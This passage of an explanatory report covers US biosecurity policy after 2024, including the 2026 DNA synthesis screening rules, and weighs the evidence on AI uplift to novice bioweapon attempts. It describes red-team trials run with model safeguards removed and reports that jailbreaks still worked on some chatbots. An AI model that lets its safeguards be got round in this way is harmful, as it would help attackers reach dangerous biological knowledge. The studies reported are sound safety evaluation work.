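One likely explanation is that few people were left to do the work. In August 2026 the Washington Post published an investigation of the White House's biosecurity staff, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. Three former officials told the Post that by the end of Biden's term the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, who coordinated the many agencies involved and gave senior officials scientific advice. The team shrank quickly after Trump returned, and at times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

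According to the former officials, a small and changing group filled in, including a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the subject and an Air Force doctor. In the same cutbacks, the administration closed the White House pandemic office and the National Security Council's health security unit. It also broke up parts of Homeland Security and of the intelligence director's office that had dealt with biological threats.

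These sources were anonymous and had lost colleagues or jobs to the cuts, so they may have had a grievance. But most had worked for both Biden and Trump, and one of their main complaints was easy to check, since the revised screening policy was by then a year late. Paul Friedrichs, who ran the pandemic office under Biden, said on the record that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared.

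The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several federal departments also fell, though only slightly, in the first year of Trump's second term, after peaking in 2024. The administration proposed further cuts.

A White House official replied that the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". The official called Biden's screening policy inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people who had worked on it, and said the White House had been developing its own for over a year. The official did not address the staffing changes.

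By then officials were paying more attention to the subject. A person familiar with the meetings told the Post that OpenAI had recently given the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risks. Politico reported that the White House was starting an initiative with a senior health official. The Post said the wider change in attitude began in the spring, when new AI models proved able to break into computer networks. Officials who had rejected government checks on unreleased models then began to favour them.

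### The screening policy of November 2026

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), appeared on 5 November 2026. It keeps Biden's funding condition, but a supplier can no longer qualify by vouching for itself. According to NTI, a supplier must be certified and must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
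|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier complies | Its own attestation | Certification, with NIST testing of suppliers and screening software |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening software providers also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop machines | Makers check the buyer | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions offline |
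| Penalty | None of its own | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for finding them, which should remove some of the guesswork that worried Ram. The policy invokes the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so falsely claiming compliance can have legal as well as administrative consequences.

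One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which changes the incentives a good deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university receives $100 million a year in federal research money and that a forbidden purchase carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a full five-year ban. The expected loss in dollars is:

$$0.001 \times 5 \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 500{,}000$$

A university has a strong reason to watch what its laboratories buy, because no saving on a DNA order would be worth losing its federal funding. A private company with no federal funding doesn't face that risk. The policy says that agencies should encourage its use for all orders, but NTI found no means of enforcing that.

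The journal Science reported "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes the article in Chinese and gives the experts' reasons. Drew Endy of Stanford University thought that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt, the senior researcher on the MIT classroom exercise, welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague and doubted that it would catch customers who split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the requirements for synthesis machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers may, but need not, offer to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories.

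Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only inside the United States. This is a serious objection because China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Mehta and Hopkins had argued a few months earlier that American rules can still spread abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers have a commercial reason to comply. That incentive should work for companies that sell to American universities, but not for others.

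The government is phasing in the policy over 340 days, ending in October 2027, four years after Biden first ordered a screening framework. NIST has to do most of the preparation, including writing the standards, verifying the software and testing the suppliers. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy was unsure whether the money would arrive. Without it, the policy could again rely on suppliers' unverified assurances.

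### What the AI Action Plan said about biology

The administration had announced the direction of its screening policy much earlier, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan was a strategy document, so it set priorities for agencies but created no duties for anyone else. Hopkins lists three main items in the plan's biosecurity section. One would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and customers, and would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Under another, OSTP was to bring suppliers and officials together to find a way to share data about suspicious customers. Under the third, CAISI and the national security agencies were to build and maintain tests of AI models for security risks.

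NSTM-6 carries out much of the first item. For data sharing, Hopkins suggested that a third party run a database that no supplier could search, and thought Congress would probably have to pay for it. Her centre had recommended several of the plan's biosecurity items, so her approval was not independent, but she explained what each item would need in order to work.

In Executive Order 14110, Biden had ordered agencies to look for government data that might help people make weapons. On biological data, the Action Plan mostly called for more and better data for training AI, with quality standards for datasets and a possible programme to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land. But it also included secure computing facilities where researchers could use restricted federal data. Hopkins recommended also leaving potential pandemic pathogens out of the sequencing programme or protecting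 the data on them, and limiting access to the small share of new biological data that could raise the risk of a pandemic.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation, and in 2025 the administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI remained part of NIST and continued to work through voluntary agreements with AI companies. It kept biology among its subjects, and the Action Plan put it in charge of evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks.

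Outsiders have difficulty judging how thoroughly CAISI tests for biological risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Senators had the same difficulty with Anthropic's unpublished study in 2023, but the government can see the results of CAISI's tests.

Hopkins worried that CAISI might use up its budget on lesser dangers if it copied the many expensive biological evaluations that the leading companies already run. She wanted CAISI to start from the worst outcome, a pandemic, work out which model abilities could contribute to one, and design tests only for those. This list of tests would be shorter and easier to defend, but it could miss a model that helps with smaller attacks, which are easier to carry out and perhaps more likely.

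She also wanted CAISI to offer tests to the developers of a very small number of biological design tools. She suggested choosing the tools by their training data, their generality and how easily they work with other models, as well as by computing power. This would select models more carefully than the 2023 threshold, but it depends on developers agreeing to take part. CSIS made a similar recommendation and proposed using the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies that test AI for national security risks.

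CSIS warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened NIST and CAISI while the Action Plan was giving both more work. Two years after Amodei's testimony, CSIS still quoted his 2023 forecast as one reason for urgency, but by then it could also cite companies' published test results.

### An order about hacking

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security, on 2 June 2026. It comes closest to the testing parts of Executive Order 14110, and the Congressional Research Service finds some of the tasks in the two orders similar. The National Security Agency and other bodies were to develop a classified benchmark by 1 August and use it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

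The benchmark measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the order does not cover models on the basis of their biological ability. The strongest general models tend to be good at both, so officials may well get early access to the chatbots that matter most for biology, and could use some of the 30 days to test their biological ability. The order would not cover a biological design tool, however dangerous, because such a tool cannot carry out cyberattacks.

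Several researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, commented on the order the day Trump signed it. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects their comments. Theo Bearman recommended that the government also judge models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities. Otherwise, he argued, it might not see other dangers before they materialised. He also doubted that 30 days was long enough, because outside testers had struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. O'Brien wanted the process to cover models that companies use internally and never release, and wanted the government to hire specialists in risks such as biosecurity as well as in cyber defence.

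The order did not require developers to obtain a licence or submit their models, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration had earlier required Anthropic, Amodei's company, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The concern was hacking rather than biological attacks, and ChinaTalk says the administration later lifted the ban. Amodei had agreed in 2023 that there should be a way to recall an unsafe model.

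### The 2023 provisions and their nearest equivalents

| Executive Order 14110 | Nearest federal equivalent in late 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report training plans and biological red-team results | Voluntary access to models through CAISI and Executive Order 14409 | No duty to report, and the 2026 order selects models by cyber ability |
| Lower compute threshold for biological models | No clear equivalent | Design tools depend on voluntary testing |
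| Guidance, benchmarks and tools for testing biological risk | CAISI's evaluations and voluntary standards | Similar aims, with an uncertain budget |
| Screening as a condition of federal research money | NSTM-6 | Outside verification and penalties, in full force from October 2027 |
| Security reviews of federal data | Plans for secure access to restricted data | No general review of what agencies hold |

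Screening is the only one of these measures that became stricter. All the arrangements in the middle column depend on presidential policy or companies' consent, so a later president could drop them as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

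## Was the two-to-three-year forecast right?

Amodei's forecast period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Nobody publicly identified a biological attack in that year that AI had made possible, but he had forecast in writing only a "substantial risk" that models without appropriate safeguards could supply all the missing knowledge for such an attack.

Whether the forecast was right depends on what information models can provide, what untrained people can do with it in a laboratory, and whether attacks followed. It could be right on one of these and wrong on another.

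| Question | What would support the forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| What do models know? | Without safeguards, they reliably answer questions that only specialists could answer before | Important gaps remain at the end of the window |
| What can novices do with them? | Novices with a model complete practical work that similar novices with only the internet cannot | No difference, in a trial large enough to find one |
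| Did attacks follow? | An attack or serious attempt in which a model supplied scarce knowledge | Very little, because such attacks are so rare |

The written forecast is mainly about knowledge. The spoken one, that many more people could carry out attacks, also depends on novices being able to turn knowledge into practical work. Amodei did not give a probability. If he meant a 20 per cent chance, models falling short by July 2026 would not refute him, because that was always the more likely outcome. The evidence can still show whether his reasoning was sound and his timing sensible.

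### Two early studies found little

In January 2024 RAND published a comparison of teams planning an attack on paper with and without a language model, the kind of exercise Casagrande had described to senators. He had reported an early advantage in operational planning, but the published comparison showed no significant advantage overall. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the human studies since 2023, lists 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64 for the RAND study. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a real advantage.

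OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a larger study, also from early 2024, of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave some people in each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest only the internet. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Answers from people with GPT-4 were also slightly more complete. OpenAI called the gains mild and reported that they were not statistically significant.

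That last conclusion depended on how strict the test was. OpenAI had measured five things at five stages of the process for two groups, which allows up to 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 did nothing, two or three of those would still pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. For all 50, that would give:

$$\frac{0.05}{50} = 0.001$$

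Under OpenAI's correction, a gain would count only if luck would produce it less than once in a thousand tries. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected that this was too severe and could hide a real advantage for the experts. His objection was reasonable, because the correction prevents false alarms by making real effects easier to miss, and in a safety test a missed effect may be the worse mistake. OpenAI itself discussed the limits of statistical significance as a measure of risk.

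Even if the 0.88-point gain had been statistically significant, it would not have shown how much likelier an attack was to succeed. Both studies examined information and planning and involved no laboratory work. They are still evidence against 2024, the earliest date Amodei mentioned at the hearing.

### What models knew when the window opened

The evidence on knowledge changed quickly in 2025. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks Pannu cited to the House that December, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in difficult experiments and how to fix it. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own specialities.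 The latest models in 2026 scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

The experts did better than 22 per cent suggests. As Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain, each question in this format lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. Someone who judges 80 per cent of individual statements correctly would get a question with five statements right only about a third of the time:

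$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A score of 61 per cent is therefore impressive, but the model still got about four questions in ten at least partly wrong, so it was some way from filling in *all* the missing pieces.

Other tests covered longer tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes the benchmark of laboratory-robot and design tasks that Pannu also cited, and reports a physical test in which a robot successfully carried out instructions written by an OpenAI model. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times.

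Some specialists who test chatbots for AI companies were alarmed by the answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report, adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. Unprompted help could matter a great deal to a novice who does not know what to ask. But Relman is an expert, and his account, like Anthropic's 2023 study, does not compare the chatbot's answers with what a search would have found.

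### Why companies raised their alert levels

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons.

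Part of the evidence was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports an uplift of 2.53 times the internet group's result for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, a smaller model. The Claude users' plans also had substantially fewer critical failures.

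This result was much clearer than RAND's or OpenAI's, a difference Anthropic attributed to better models. But one fatal mistake can be enough to ruin a plan, so scoring two and a half times as high does not make it two and a half times as likely to work. Zhang and colleagues also criticize previous uplift studies for having very few participants, such as 8 to 10.

OpenAI followed in July 2025, at the start of the forecast's two-to-three-year window. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology under its own safety framework. That level is for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was taking a precaution. Google also strengthened its safeguards that year.

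These decisions came almost exactly when Amodei's forecast suggested they would, but they do not prove he was right. A company that says "We cannot rule it out" is describing how little it knows as much as how dangerous its model is. A careful company should also take precautions before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic had made the forecast, and it also wrote the rules for its own designation and ran the trial. It was fairly open about the uncertainty, describing AI-enabled biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk whose size its staff debated.

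Anthropic's later policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 concerns more capable attackers, such as a team with expert members and moderate resources, and novel weapons that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, though without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding is serious, but it concerns a small group, whereas Amodei forecast that many more people would become capable.

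### Novices at a computer

Two studies in February 2026 tested novices directly, and their results seem at first to conflict. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology a set of difficult tasks on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some tasks used questions from existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and others involved programming. For each task, a participant could use either the internet alone or the internet and several leading AI models.

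The paper reports that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is a ratio of odds, which makes the effect sound slightly larger than it was. Average accuracy without models was about 5 per cent, so with models the odds of a correct answer become roughly:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.22$$

Those odds correspond to an accuracy of about 18 per cent, close to the paper's figure of just over 17 per cent. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times, still a very large gain. On the virology test, novices scored 5 per cent without models and 28 per cent with them, compared with 22 per cent for experts.

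Models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. The novices were apparently not getting the best from the models, or were overruling good answers. There was also one task on which models gave no advantage, and for that one the researchers had handed everybody the key scientific paper. Models may therefore have helped on other tasks partly by finding the right source. (The researchers had also left out part of this task's instructions by mistake, so its result is less reliable than the others.)

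### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the test in a laboratory instead of on a computer. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology turned off.

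Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks that stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

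Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

The interval is so wide because almost all the participants failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 people with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Hong and colleagues give the predictions as 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them, or about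 9 and 21 successes. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Some of the other results favoured the models:

- On one of the core tasks, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded and 55 per cent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also got there about six days sooner.
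- More people with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This sounds more impressive than it is, because the steps follow one another and anyone who gets ahead early counts again at each later one.
- When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, there is about an 85 per cent chance that models help at all.

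The pooled analysis makes better use of the data, but the researchers added it after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports no significant advantage on the full set of core tasks but a positive trend, which seems a fair summary. A sceptic can rightly say that the trial found no significant effect, and a cautious company can rightly reply that it did not rule out a doubling.

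Anthropic helped pay for this work. In 2025 it announced that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Hong and colleagues list as a funder. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the main result was inconvenient for Anthropic, whose chief executive had issued the warning.

### Why test scores and laboratory results came apart

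The tests and the trial gave different results partly because they measured different things. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the facts that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter, and so may ask the model a worse question. The novice is also less likely to notice a wrong answer. Neither problem appears when researchers test a model by itself.

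Some laboratory skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people with models came to find them less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Using the models more did not predict success on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check. Forty per cent of those who had models never uploaded a picture to ask what was wrong.

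Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. According to Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

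That analysis makes the trial less reassuring. More accurate models could quickly improve novices' chances if they failed because the models misled them, but better models might not have helped much if the novices had lacked only hands-on practice.

Other evidence suggests that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many experts believed. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some without. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. In the larger trial, more than half of the internet group completed a core task that the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Basic laboratory work may be easier for beginners than experts assume, with or without AI, although nearly all participants in the trial still failed to complete the full sequence.

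### How far the trial reaches into the window

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, so it is good evidence about the start of Amodei's forecast window but much weaker evidence about the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because newer systems make fewer errors in some kinds of biological analysis and people are getting better at using them.

Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But a determined person could spend more than eight weeks on it, recruit somebody with experience, or use tools built on top of a chatbot.

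As the forecast period was ending, nobody had repeated the trial with 2026 models. In June 2026 the newsletter mattsbiodefense described an essay by Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who considered the trial the only sufficiently large study of its kind. He estimated that a proper laboratory study would cost millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for a good knowledge test. Götting recommended using the cheaper tests to monitor models between laboratory studies, without treating their scores as a conclusive measure of the danger.

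*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either a new model called Beam or Kimi K3, which anyone can download. The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. More importantly, the comparison group already had a capable AI model, so the trial cannot measure how much AI helps beyond the internet alone. The design is reasonable for deciding whether to release Beam. But if every developer compares its new model with the last one, each may find only a small increase in risk while the total keeps growing.

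Results from novices may not apply to other people either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, argues that lone attackers mainly gain information and help with problems, while organised groups can combine that help with skills and equipment they already have. Governments with weapons programmes might gain proportionally less, but a small improvement to those programmes could matter more. The review also warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests and laboratory trials. Anthropic's 2.53, Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 and Hong and colleagues' 1.4 measure different quantities.

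### What safeguards do to the score

Companies strengthened their safeguards just as the forecast window opened, so the written forecast is hard to judge from real-world events. A year without attacks could mean that the safeguards worked or that there was never much danger. Trials that removed safeguards provide better evidence. Anthropic removed them completely in its planning trial, and Hong and colleagues removed them in part by turning off the filters.

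In practice, the safeguards were far from complete. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants with models did not mention any difficulty getting past them, and concluded that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it. They were also answering test questions, which a model may treat differently from an open request for a weapon. Only 11 per cent of participants used Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 filters, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest protection available at the time.

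Still, biosecurity experts told the New York Times in April 2026 that well-known jailbreaks continued to work on some chatbots, and one compared the protections to a flimsy fence. Openly released models, which Amodei had warned about in 2023, are another gap in the protections. Appropriate safeguards were therefore only partly in place in 2026, whereas Amodei had described a world without them.

### Whether attacks followed

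Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, written early in 2026, notes that no AI-enabled biological attack had yet happened. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says more narrowly that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project by itself or releasing a pathogen.

A year without an attack is almost no evidence against the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a large biological attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and that AI triples it. The chances of a year with no attack are then:

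$$1 - 0.001 = 0.999 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.003 = 0.997$$

In either case, almost every year would pass without an attack. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer was that most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the skill.

NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports on two cases that year in which investigators found that people had used AI while preparing conventional attacks. Both men could have found similar information elsewhere, but the cases make it harder to argue that violent people would not think to ask a chatbot.

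In early 2026, some users asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and received answers to some of their questions, according to *WSJ*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities. People familiar with such exchanges could not tell which requests were serious and which were attempts to test the chatbot.

In September 2026, two months after the forecast period ended, Anthropic reported that it had blocked five worrying cases. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) says they involved scientists. Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek account of that newspaper's analysis, adds that some requests appeared to come from state laboratories. If these people wanted weapons, the cases are evidence that trained staff saw some value in a chatbot, but they don't match the many new and inexperienced attackers Amodei had described to the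 Senate.

### How sceptics and worried researchers read the evidence

Sceptics emphasise how many things have to go right for an attack to succeed. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that models help with research and planning but argues that most of the remaining steps are physical. If each of seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, all seven will succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. She notes that fewer than 8 per cent of novices in the laboratory trial completed even a basic version of the work. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, also stresses the gap between theory and practice. Drew Endy told the New York Times in September 2026 that the net effect of models like Claude on present risk was "relatively limited", and worried more about future models built specifically for biology.

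The same arithmetic can support the other side. If AI made each of Olvera's seven steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the total would change from

$$0.5^7 \approx 0.008 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.7^7 \approx 0.08$$

That is a tenfold increase from an improvement that looks modest at each step. An attacker would still fail more than nine times in ten, but the increase should matter to a society that faces many attempts. The trial results give reason to doubt this calculation, though. Over three independent tasks, a factor of 1.4 would compound to about 2.7, yet Hong and colleagues estimated only 1.3 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. People who succeed at one task are probably more likely to succeed at the next, and help with an easy task does not enable anyone to complete a hard one.

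Worried researchers put more weight on the trend. Between early 2024 and early 2026, novices' gains on paper and computer tasks went from mild and not significant to large and significant, although the tasks and participants also changed. Götting told Transformer that typing a question and getting everything in one answer is starkly different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers should either show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards before release.

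Both sides accept most of the data but disagree about what to assume until someone tests newer models in a laboratory. Sceptics expect physical work to remain the limiting factor, as it has been for decades. Worried researchers think a model that corrects a novice's mistakes day after day will gradually replace the mentor. The finding that models often gave bad advice in 2025 slightly supports the worried side, because developers know how to reduce bad advice.

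### Scoring the forecast

Amodei was largely right about the models' knowledge, and his timing was good. In 2023 his company's model gave expert answers only sometimes. Within two years, leading models beat most virologists on questions about their own specialities, and by 2026 they had improved further. His word "all" was too strong, since the models still made many errors on the hardest tests and misled novices in the laboratory.

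The forecast is unproven on practical ability. The only large trial found no significant advantage in completing the core tasks. Its best estimate for a typical task is a modest gain, but the result is also consistent with no gain. This is evidence against many more people being able to carry out an attack in July 2025, when the forecast window opens, but it doesn't settle whether they could in July 2026, when it ends. The version Amodei told the senators, which left out the condition about safeguards, therefore has much less support than the version he wrote.

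The trial also showed that the weak step in his extrapolation was the one from knowledge to laboratory success. Knowledge improved roughly as he expected, but success did not follow from it in any simple way, and the forecasters who assumed it would were badly wrong about the trial's results.

A month before the window closed, Amodei did not treat the forecast as fulfilled. The letter he signed in June 2026 still described the loss of the knowledge barriers as only a possibility. Pannu, who testified in the middle of the window, had also been cautious about timing.

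A new laboratory trial could still change the score, because the forecast was about what models could do by July 2026, whether or not anyone had measured it by then. Researchers could test models from that month with safeguards off, and include people with some laboratory training as well as novices. They would need many more than 153 participants to detect a doubling of a very low success rate. Funding may be available, since Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports £100 million in government funding for the lab, with up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic.
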